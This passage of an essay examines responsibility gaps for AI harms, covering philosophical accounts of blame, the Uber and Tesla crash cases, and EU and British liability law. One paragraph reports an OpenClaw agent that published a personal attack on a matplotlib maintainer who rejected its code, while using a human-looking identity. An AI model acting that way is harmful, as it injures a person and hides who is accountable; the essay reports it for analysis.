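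The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defended a related view about autonomous weapons in 2019. A commander who deploys such a weapon does not choose whom it hits. Himmelreich argues that she still controls whether it causes harm, because the harm occurs if she deploys it and not if she holds it back, and the same is true in all relevantly similar situations. His argument covers only commanders who could have held the weapon back without risk of harm.

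*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, also holds the commander responsible. It argues that human decisions in war have always been opaque, and that an AI system's records may make it easier to trace what happened. Those records provide evidence against a commander rather than absolving her. On this view, the real ethical problem is that the system may not be predictable enough.

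Himmelreich sets aside what a person must know to deserve blame, so he answers only half of Matthias's first premise. The bank manager who switched on the system controlled whether it refused anyone. With the untested system, she also should have known about the danger. In the invoicing case, she knew only that something unexpected might happen, as it might with most tools and with loan officers. Leaving the system off was risky too, because officers working alone would have turned away other good borrowers. Deploying the system was therefore wrong only if its risks were unreasonable.

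Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed a test of reasonableness in 2016. Engineers build bridges to withstand certain loads, and occasionally a bridge collapses even though everyone took proper care. Similarly, Simpson and Müller would accept learning systems if society reduces the overall risk and keeps each person's risk as low as the technology allows. If the bank met that standard in the invoicing case, nobody would be to blame, and Simpson and Müller would see no moral problem in that.

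Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this nearly assumes what it needs to prove, because lawyers and engineers are still arguing about what reasonable care means for AI. They are right that a bank can't look up how many trades to test or how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. That is a reason to set standards, but it doesn't show that a bank that met a good standard would still deserve blame.

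### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest addressing all four gaps by designing for "meaningful human control", an idea that began in the political debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and a colleague gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to behave differently when those reasons or the facts change. A network that identifies cows by the grass around them is often right, but it fails this condition because it responds to the wrong feature. So does a credit system that responds to postcodes when the bank cares about ability to repay.

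The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. At a bank, different people could easily have these two kinds of understanding. The vendor's engineers might know that the system is unreliable for irregular incomes but assume that the officer makes the decisions. The officer might accept that the decisions are hers but believe that the system is reliable. Nobody would meet the condition, even if everyone was honest.

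The bank cannot show that the untested system meets either condition. In the invoicing case, the network stops tracking the bank's reasons when the app changes its wording. The tracing condition could still hold if the head of lending understood that networks can perform badly on unfamiliar data and had agreed to answer for the results. A regulator would then know whom to question. But agreeing to answer would not make her blameworthy, since she took every precaution a careful person would have taken. Meaningful human control is therefore more useful for organising a bank in advance than for deciding who was at fault afterwards.

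Opacity makes the tracking condition hard to verify. The 2018 definition requires a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", but a bank can learn what an opaque network responds to only through limited tests, and in the invoicing case those tests revealed nothing wrong. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A system that carried out a manager's wish to avoid lending in a poor neighbourhood could meet both conditions. There would be no responsibility gap, because the manager would be to blame.

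### Denying the gap or welcoming it

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts those who reply to Matthias into people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who find them worrying. Daniel Tigard doubts that they exist in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. Either the harm can be traced to a person, who is then responsible, or blaming anyone would be inappropriate and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard also suggests that it might be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in certain ways.

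On this view, the bank's managers are responsible for the untested system, but in the invoicing case the carpenter has simply had bad luck, as if a storm had damaged her van. That is a reasonable conclusion about one refusal. But a bank, unlike a storm, responds to incentives. If it regularly refuses good borrowers, it has chosen to run its business that way and can be held responsible for that choice, even if nobody could have foreseen any individual refusal.

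Other philosophers argue that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. This view fits the untested system well if the vendor, the manager and the compliance officer all neglected the same check. It is less convincing in the invoicing case, where none of them neglected anything.

Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the dispute repeats older debates about responsibility in general. The invoicing case supports them. Two people could agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whom to blame, because one thinks blame always requires foresight and so blames nobody, while the other thinks control is enough and blames the manager.

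Danaher thinks people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and whoever decides must fail to meet one of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may feel guilty whatever she does. He says people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, while handing it to a machine may spare everyone some of it, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

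Danaher's argument does not apply to the carpenter, because the bank had no competing obligation that forced it to refuse her, and in the invoicing case the refusal was an ordinary mistake. The argument fits the case of the last intensive care bed better, but even there the hospital must decide how the system ranks patients, so someone still makes part of the tragic choice. Danaher does not claim that all responsibility gaps are good, and he accepts that some systems could make such choices more burdensome.

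### Measuring responsibility by degree

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that allows for degrees of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's act decisive, meaning that the outcome would have changed if she had acted differently. The degree is 0 if her act was not a cause of the outcome.

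Suppose a committee of 11 at the bank votes on whether to buy the system. If the vote is 11–0, five other members would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one supporter's vote would decide the result. So k is 5, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, k is 0, and each of the six in the majority has a degree of 1. Those six degrees add up to 6, so degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total.

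The measure shows how responsibility can weaken when many people contribute to the same outcome, but it does not measure fault. A member who voted after careful study has the same degree of responsibility as one who took a bribe. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations she thought possible. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knew who had the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

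To calculate k, someone must know the causal model, meaning how the acts combine to produce the outcome. Suppose the vendor's score, a credit bureau's record and an officer's note all counted against the carpenter. If the bank refuses applicants only when all three are negative, each is decisive and has a degree of 1. If any two are enough, each has a degree of 1/2, and if one is enough, 1/3. In older software, someone could read the rule in the code. If a neural network combined the three, perhaps nobody knows which of these figures is right.

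Engineers can recover part of the causal model by rerunning the carpenter's file with one item changed, and then with two. The effect of earlier choices, such as which past loans the vendor used for training, is much harder to test. The vendor would have to retrain the network on different records, and do so many times, because training starts from random weights and any one new network might give the carpenter a different result for reasons unrelated to the records. The measure is therefore hardest to apply to the people who built the system, although their choices affect every applicant.

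### When each party could have done nothing alone

Even if everyone knows how the actions combine, it may be unclear who is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if she had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If nobody had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. If several people did, responsibility is diffuse and each can blame the others.

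In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board rejects a prisoner's petition, the state executes him, and he later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have saved him by itself, because the governor might still have refused, and the governor could not have overruled the board. Neither is responsible by this definition, and reversing the order in which they decide would not change that. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, if both opposed clemency, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends on how strictly one defines responsibility.

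A bank creates the same structure if it requires both a pass from the vendor's system and an officer's approval. It could remove the formal gap by letting the officer decide last and approve a loan whatever the score. She could then have prevented any wrongful refusal. But if she cannot tell which scores are wrong, this may only make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the system's errors.

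Jiang and Naumov also examine how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps in advance. A procedure has no gaps if, for every combination of actions that ends badly, at least one person could have prevented the outcome regardless of what those after her did. They prove that checking this is "Π3-complete", which means that computer scientists know no efficient method that works in general. Checking for diffusion is somewhat easier ("Π2-complete"), and so, unexpectedly, is checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion.

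With only three parties, a bank could list every combination in a table. A long chain of suppliers and AI agents might be too complicated to check, even though the proofs cover only procedures in which everyone acts once in a fixed order. The bank would first need to know how each party's actions affect the result.

### The crash in Tempe

After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, investigators had much of the causal information that they had lacked at Williston. On the night of 18 March, the test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the car's software had classified her in the seconds before the crash.

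The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later classified her as a bicycle. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her previous movements. It therefore failed to predict that she would keep walking into the car's lane.

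The system recognised that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own software was driving. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her, at about 39 miles per hour. Investigators could see that ignoring her earlier movements was dangerous without knowing why the software had mistaken her for a vehicle.

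Matthias's argument does not excuse Uber, because anyone designing a self-driving car can foresee that people will cross roads outside crosswalks. The safety driver could probably have stopped in time if she had been watching the road, and Uber might have prevented the death by leaving Volvo's braking on or designing its software differently. Because any one of these changes might have been enough, more than one party could have a degree of responsibility of 1 in Chockler and Halpern's terms.

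Even so, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family and had to answer to the Safety Board for its design, but the Board can only make recommendations.

Proving that one driver was looking at a phone is easier than proving that one engineer's share of a design was criminal. The investigators could identify the dangerous parts of the design, but many people had contributed to those parts, and the finding did not single out one person to prosecute. Likewise, a full explanation of the carpenter's refusal might reveal five small mistakes at three companies, and the officer might still be the only person to suffer any consequences.

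### Unaccountability as a feature of the arrangement

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems leave nobody able to give an account, however hard everyone tries. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". To identify the conditions that produce it, they analysed 15 research papers and then 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals. They sorted the results into nine categories with 20 themes, and turned each theme into a question that a regulator or company could ask about a system.

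Some of the themes are familiar, such as opacity and the spread of responsibility between organisations, but the interviews added others. In 20 passages, interviewees described practitioners who were unaware of the accountability standards for their work or had no contact with them, a problem that appeared in none of the 15 papers. The framework also includes "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. The loan officer would be in this position if the bank expected her to answer for refusals she could not reverse.

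Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-looking identity, and the person running it went unidentified for more than a week. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case.

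That number is hard to interpret. Some of the questions, such as whether the AI system can understand and learn from consequences as moral accountability requires, would probably get the same answer for any current system, including the bank's. The researchers also chose an unusually autonomous agent and relied on three public sources about it. One researcher coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the categories. The interviews came from a broader project that had not asked about every condition. The study can help identify kinds of problem to look for, but it does not measure how common they are.

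Its strongest claim also needs qualification. Nguyen and colleagues say that accountability is conceptually impossible when only a machine could bear it, because a machine cannot experience punishment or remorse. But a forum can usually look for an organisation or a person instead. As one interviewee put it, someone bitten by a dog sues the owner. In the OpenClaw case the owner was hidden, and a rule requiring people to register their agents could have helped identify him or her.

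The researchers consider most of their conditions neither easy nor impossible to fix, and accept that new rules or incentives could change them. Where no such change would make accountability possible, they suggest restricting the use of the system or making people liable for its harm regardless of fault. Under the second option, the carpenter in the invoicing case could receive compensation without anyone having to prove that the bank had been careless.

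## How liability law works when the cause cannot be proved

Even if the carpenter did not have to prove that the bank was careless, she could still lose her claim. She would have to show that she lost the contract because of the refusal, and the customer might have hired someone else anyway. A claimant normally has to prove fault or, where the law does not require fault, a defect in a product. She also has to prove damage and causation, meaning that the fault or defect caused the damage. English and American civil courts usually apply the balance of probabilities, so she wins if her version is more likely than not to be true.

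Opacity can get in the way of each of these. Suppose a hospital buys a system that sets doses of a blood thinner, and a patient has a serious bleed. To prove fault, he has to identify what a careful developer would have done differently, which is hard if nobody knows what the system based the dose on. To prove a defect, he has to show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. One bleed is poor evidence of that, because patients of careful doctors bleed too. His injury is easy to prove, but a patient who had a stroke after too low a dose might never learn that a system had chosen the dose.

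Causation has at least two links here. The defect must have caused a wrong dose, and that dose must have caused the bleed. If a doctor approved the dose, the maker can also argue that the doctor would have chosen the same dose without the system.

### Sixty bleeds, twenty of them due to the system

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 patients have a serious bleed when doctors choose the doses, and 60 do when the system chooses them. Assume for now that the system prevents none of the original 40. It then causes 20 bleeds, and the chance that it caused any particular patient's bleed is:

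probability of causation = (60 − 40) / 60 = 1/3

The probability that the system caused any one patient's bleed is one in three. The law requires more than one in two, so all 60 patients lose in court, although the system injured 20 of them. The maker pays nothing unless its system more than doubles the number of bleeds, and then it pays for more harm than it caused. If 100 patients bled, the probability would be 60 per cent, and all 100 could recover their full losses, including the 40 who would have bled anyway.

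Under proportional liability, the maker pays each patient a share of their loss equal to the probability that the system caused it. If a bleed costs a patient £90,000, each of the 60 patients receives £30,000. The maker pays £1.8 million in total, which equals the cost of the 20 bleeds the system caused, so the maker has a reason to spend up to that much on preventing them. But those 20 patients receive only a third of the loss the system caused them, and the other 40 receive money for injuries it did not cause.

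English judges have mostly refused to award damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1987, a 13-year-old boy had injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital missed the injury for five days. He was left disabled, but would have had a 75 per cent chance of the disability even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of full damages for the disability. The Lords awarded nothing for it, because the fall had probably made it inevitable before he reached the hospital. In 2006 the Lords did divide damages between employers who had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, since nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. Parliament overrode that ruling within months and made each employer liable for the whole loss.

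The one-in-three figure holds only if the system prevents no bleeds. If it causes 30 and prevents 10, the total is still 60, but the probability that it caused a given patient's bleed is one half. If it prevents all 40 bleeds that would have happened under doctors, it must cause all 60 that do happen. One third is therefore the lowest probability that fits the totals. A system that makes different mistakes from doctors can injure many people without raising the total.

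To get a better figure, experts would have to look at individual patients. They could rerun the system on each file, ask independent doctors what dose they would have given, and identify the patients whose doses were far too high. If this separated the 20 injured patients from the other 40, it would also change what the maker owes. In the table, the original assumption applies again, and only causation is in dispute.

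| Rule | Maker pays if nobody can identify the 20 | Maker pays if the 20 are identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | £0 | £1.8 million |
| Proportional liability | £1.8 million | £1.8 million |
| Reversed burden, if only evidence about the individual patient can meet it | £5.4 million | £1.8 million |

Under the ordinary burden of proof, the maker loses £1.8 million if it finds out which patients its system injured and those patients learn of it. Proportional liability removes that penalty, and reversing the burden of proof rewards the maker for investigating. The maker has other reasons to investigate, such as keeping its customers, but the ordinary rule discourages it from doing so.

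### What other legal devices encourage

A court can sometimes infer negligence from the event itself. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. The court held that he did not have to explain how it fell, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people take care. This reasoning applies when a self-driving car drives into a wall on a clear day, but not when a patient has a bleed that could happen under any doctor's care. The defendant can rebut the inference by proving that it took proper care, so it has a stronger incentive to document its precautions than to find the cause.

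Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives two traditional reasons for strict liability: manufacturers can spread losses through insurance and prices, and injured people struggle to obtain evidence of carelessness. Because a strictly liable manufacturer pays however careful it was, it gains from finding faults that a court would not have expected it to look for. But an injured patient must still prove causation, so the manufacturer can profit when nobody knows what caused a particular injury. It also has no reason to tell competitors what it learned, a problem Stilgoe called the privatisation of learning.

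Reversing the burden of proof gives the maker the strongest reason to be able to explain its system, but also a reason to prefer a persuasive explanation to a true one. Post-hoc methods give it plenty of explanations to choose from. If the maker cannot explain anything, it pays £5.4 million for £1.8 million of harm, and may withdraw a system whose other benefits were worth keeping.

Court-ordered disclosure gives the patient the maker's test results and incident reports. A company that never investigated has little to hand over, so a disclosure rule without a penalty can discourage it from writing anything down. Disclosure can also settle disputes before they reach court. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a report on a German parliamentary hearing, records the law professor Gerhard Wagner's argument that a defendant will volunteer evidence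 if it could deter a hopeless lawsuit. Voluntary disclosure helps defendants whose evidence supports them more than it helps patients who need evidence that would hurt the defendant.

Compulsory insurance ensures that someone can pay compensation. An insurer that handles claims from many hospitals may notice a pattern that no single hospital could see, and it can charge makers more if they cannot explain why their systems failed. But if every maker pays the same premium, insurance weakens their incentive to investigate failures.

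Compensation funds can pay people without identifying who caused their injuries. The American vaccine injury fund, financed by a tax on each dose, compensates people for listed injuries that appear within set periods, without requiring proof that the vaccine caused them. Such a fund would suit the 60 patients well, but an equal levy on every maker would give makers no reason to find out what went wrong. Legislators could raise the levy for makers with more claims, or require a report on each failure. At the German hearing, the consumer federation said that lawmakers should consider a fund for victims of defective products if future incidents showed a need for one, and that the state should not pay for it.

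### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with disclosure and a lighter burden of proof. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software now counts as a product, and the revised directive's preamble states that this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet and that their developers count as manufacturers.

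The carpenter cannot use the directive against the bank. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not financial loss or discrimination alone. If a defective self-driving lorry hit her, she could claim for her injuries but not for damage to a van she used only for work. For the refused loan, she would have to rely on other law. Under the GDPR, for example, she can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, but a company is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

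Once the patient with the bleed has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the maker to compile documents from existing information and present them in an understandable form. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

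The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, such as keeping logs, that was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.

In technically complex cases, if the patient would still face excessive difficulties proving a defect or causation after disclosure, he needs to show only that it is likely. The preamble's examples include a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

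The rules help when evidence is missing, but they may not help the 60 patients. The extra bleeds would be good evidence of a defect. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the Court of Justice that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The same reasoning fits a network whose copies all have the same weights.

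Causation is harder to establish. A court might presume it, because overdoses of blood thinners typically cause bleeding, but the maker could reply that two-thirds of these patients would have bled anyway. The directive does not settle whether such a statistic is enough to rebut the presumption. A patient who relied on the rule for complex cases would have to persuade the court that a one-in-three chance makes a causal link "likely", which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

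A maker can escape liability if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The maker's own ignorance is not enough, and neither is the network's opacity, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered that the defect existed. A trial might have revealed the extra bleeds without explaining them. The defence is more promising in a medical version of the invoicing case, where a laboratory starts reporting blood results in a new format and the network misreads them. The maker will argue that the defect is this particular misreading, which nobody could have discovered earlier, while the patient will argue that it is the network's failure on unfamiliar data, a kind of weakness engineers have known about for years.

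The directive also applies to cases like Matthias's learning lift. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the lift crushed someone's hand, its ability to learn would not excuse the manufacturer. The executive who missed a meeting could not claim under the directive, because it does not cover that kind of damage.

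### Uneven national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 countries under way and 13 showing no significant progress. It did not count Germany as finished, although Germany had published its act on 27 October. Ireland's government promised to meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that no draft Irish law had appeared. Patients generally cannot enforce a directive against a private party until national law gives effect to it.

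The national laws also differ. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule for complex cases, which makes the rule easier for claimants to use. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. A supplier can refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

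In September 2022 the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records that it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered companies that supplied or used high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, and the fault had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss.

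That proposal could have helped the carpenter, because national fault rules can cover discrimination and some financial losses. If she had proved that the bank neglected a legal duty to monitor its system, she might not have had to show how that neglect affected the network's output.

The European Commission listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of that year and links it to European worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. Both explanations can be true, since those worries made agreement less likely. As a result, EU law now does more for people injured by an opaque AI system than for people wrongly refused a loan or a job by one.

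Great Britain still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the older directive. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open until 14 January 2027, proposes that AI systems count as products. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes the Commission's unusual proposal that defendants in cases of exceptional difficulty should have to choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 per cent, and trying to rebut a presumption of defect. The first option resembles proportional liability, although the starting figure would be the same whether the true probability of a defect was 20 per cent or 80. A maker would also have a reason to investigate before choosing.

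### Benavides v. Tesla

Claimants in Florida have already won before a jury without explaining a network's decision. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

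Tesla blamed the crash entirely on the driver. It had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, but Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the ruling that let their main claims go to trial, which found that a jury could reasonably consider Autopilot's design defective. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do and let them use it where it was unsafe. Jurors could judge those claims from Tesla's marketing and design choices without knowing how the network had interpreted the parked vehicle.

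Evidence was still a problem. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee, who had already settled, and 33 per cent on Tesla. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. The jury divided the fault because it found that both Tesla and McGee had contributed to the crash. Tesla's 33 per cent is therefore a share of fault, unlike the one-in-three chance in the dosing example. Proportional liability would instead divide a loss because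 nobody knew whether the defendant had caused it.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victims is not reduced even if someone else's carelessness contributed to the harm. A court applying it would have made Tesla liable for all of the compensation, about $129 million by the jury's figures, and Tesla could then have sought a contribution from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so Tesla might still have paid less overall.

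Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation supports the company, arguing that its conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside.

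Jalopnik reports that the company has settled at least four other Autopilot cases since the verdict. Settlements compensate victims quickly, but they usually keep the evidence out of public view. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain treats self-driving cars differently. Under a 2018 Act, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims, who do not have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This gives the insurer a financial reason to find out why the car failed, and it has more money and expertise to do so than an injured pedestrian.

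The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who must answer for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Before the government authorises such a vehicle, a company must accept the role of "authorised self-driving entity", which makes it responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. This company will often be the manufacturer or software developer. Regulators can demand information from it, fine it or suspend the authorisation. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

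Ministers must also publish safety principles that must aim for safer roads overall and a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes driving while tired or drunk. It is also difficult to measure, because accident statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

The standard is hard to apply to a machine that makes different mistakes from people. British courts already use almost the same words to decide whether one person's driving was dangerous. They ask how far it fell below what a competent and careful driver would have done. Suppose an automated system kills 60 people over a distance in which careful human drivers would have killed 100. Twenty of the 60 die in situations that any careful person would have handled, like the one in which Joshua Brown's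 car failed to brake for a truck. The system is much safer overall, but it fails the standard 20 times if each death is judged separately. A regulator that required it to match people in every situation would ban it, and 40 more people would die over that distance.

Totals alone are not enough either, because the 20 people killed might all be cyclists or people crossing unlit roads. The standard works best as a test for authorisation, with separate minimum levels for the situations and road users that matter most. It is a poor way to decide whether a particular victim deserves compensation, and the 2018 Act does not use it for that.

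### From the model maker to the hospital

The British scheme names one responsible company for each vehicle, but most AI systems reach their users through several companies. A medical software vendor might build the hospital's dosing system by adapting one company's language model with patient records from another company. The hospital might then connect the system to its own laboratory. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that these AI supply chains lack the features that help other industries isolate a faulty part. Different inputs can lead to the same output, so engineers may be unable to trace a wrong dose to one supplier.

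Under the EU directive, the patient can claim his full loss from the vendor. He can also claim it from the company that made the model if the model was a defective component and the vendor had built it in or agreed to its use. Their contracts cannot limit what they owe him. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Volunteers who publish free software without any commercial activity are exempt, but a vendor that builds their software into a product is liable for its defects.

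A hospital that only uses the system is not liable under the directive. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially changes the system outside the original maker's control and puts the new version into service. Otherwise the patient has to sue the hospital under national law, for example for ignoring the vendor's instructions. In Britain, the liability of model makers is unsettled. Marks & Clerk note that the Law Commission is asking whether AI models should count as products, as well as the systems built with them.

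The companies then have to divide the cost among themselves. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement* reports that a group of English legal experts expects contracts to govern many such disputes, so courts may rarely need to apply the law of negligence. A large model maker can often insist on terms that protect it. The EU directive also lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software agree not to seek reimbursement from that company for defects.

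If the vendor has no such agreement and wants its money back, it may have to prove that the model was at fault. The model is as opaque to the vendor as it was to the patient, and the directive's presumptions exist to help injured people, not vendors. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensation from stopping, correcting or preventing a harm. If the vendor pays and the model maker does not, the patient is compensated, but the only company able to correct the model has little financial reason to do so. Before selling the system, a vendor can reduce that risk by negotiating for the model maker's test results and for notice of every change to the model.

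## Records, testing and investigation when no explanation is available

A vendor with the model maker's test results may still not know why its system chose one patient's dose, just as the bank does not know why its system refused the carpenter. Both companies can still describe what they wanted their systems to do, how they tested them, what the systems have done since, and how they responded when the systems failed. A regulator may need little more than this, but the carpenter probably needs more.

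### Kroll's argument

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that an institution cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its system. Somebody decided that the system was good enough for the job. That person had reasons, or should have had them, and a forum can ask for them even if nobody can follow the network's calculations. Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks people who call a system a black box should ask who chose to use it and for what purpose, instead of studying its machinery.

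He describes two ways to understand a system, using terms from logic. Intensional understanding concerns its purpose and design. A regulator could ask the bank who set the requirements, which alternatives it considered, why it rejected them and how it knows that the system meets the requirements. Extensional understanding comes from comparing the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happens afterwards. Engineers in fields such as aviation already write "assurance cases", documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended.

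Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns that well-dressed applicants repay more often. A lender that checked its model properly would reject this pattern even if it were strong, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. This example is easy because people can name clothing as the factor, but a careful check could still miss a signal like the one that let neural networks recognise patients' race in X-rays.

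An institution that trained a network on whatever data it had, without asking what the results should mean, may have nothing to tell a forum. Kroll calls this malpractice. He points out that the law holds doctors to a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome. By that standard, the bank has no defence for the system it never tested on self-employed people. In the invoicing case, Kroll would also ask what the bank did after launch. The new payment wording is an example of concept drift, a change in the world that makes the assumptions behind a model's data out of date. Kroll expects institutions to keep measuring for such changes, and a weekly count of refusals by type of income might have alerted the bank before it turned away 61 good borrowers.

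Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation. He thinks it diverts attention from discrimination against groups, gives people little real understanding of the decisions about them and leaves the institution as powerful as before. The carpenter could agree with all of this and still object that the bank has accounted for the system but not for the decision about her, since it would give every applicant the same account of how the system was designed and tested.

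Kroll mentions laws that let people see and correct the data behind a decision, which would give the carpenter some help. But she could check a long file much faster if she knew which entries had counted against her. His argument works best for a regulator deciding whether the bank may use the system at all. The carpenter also needs a record of her own case and someone with the authority to decide it again.

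### 275 million miles

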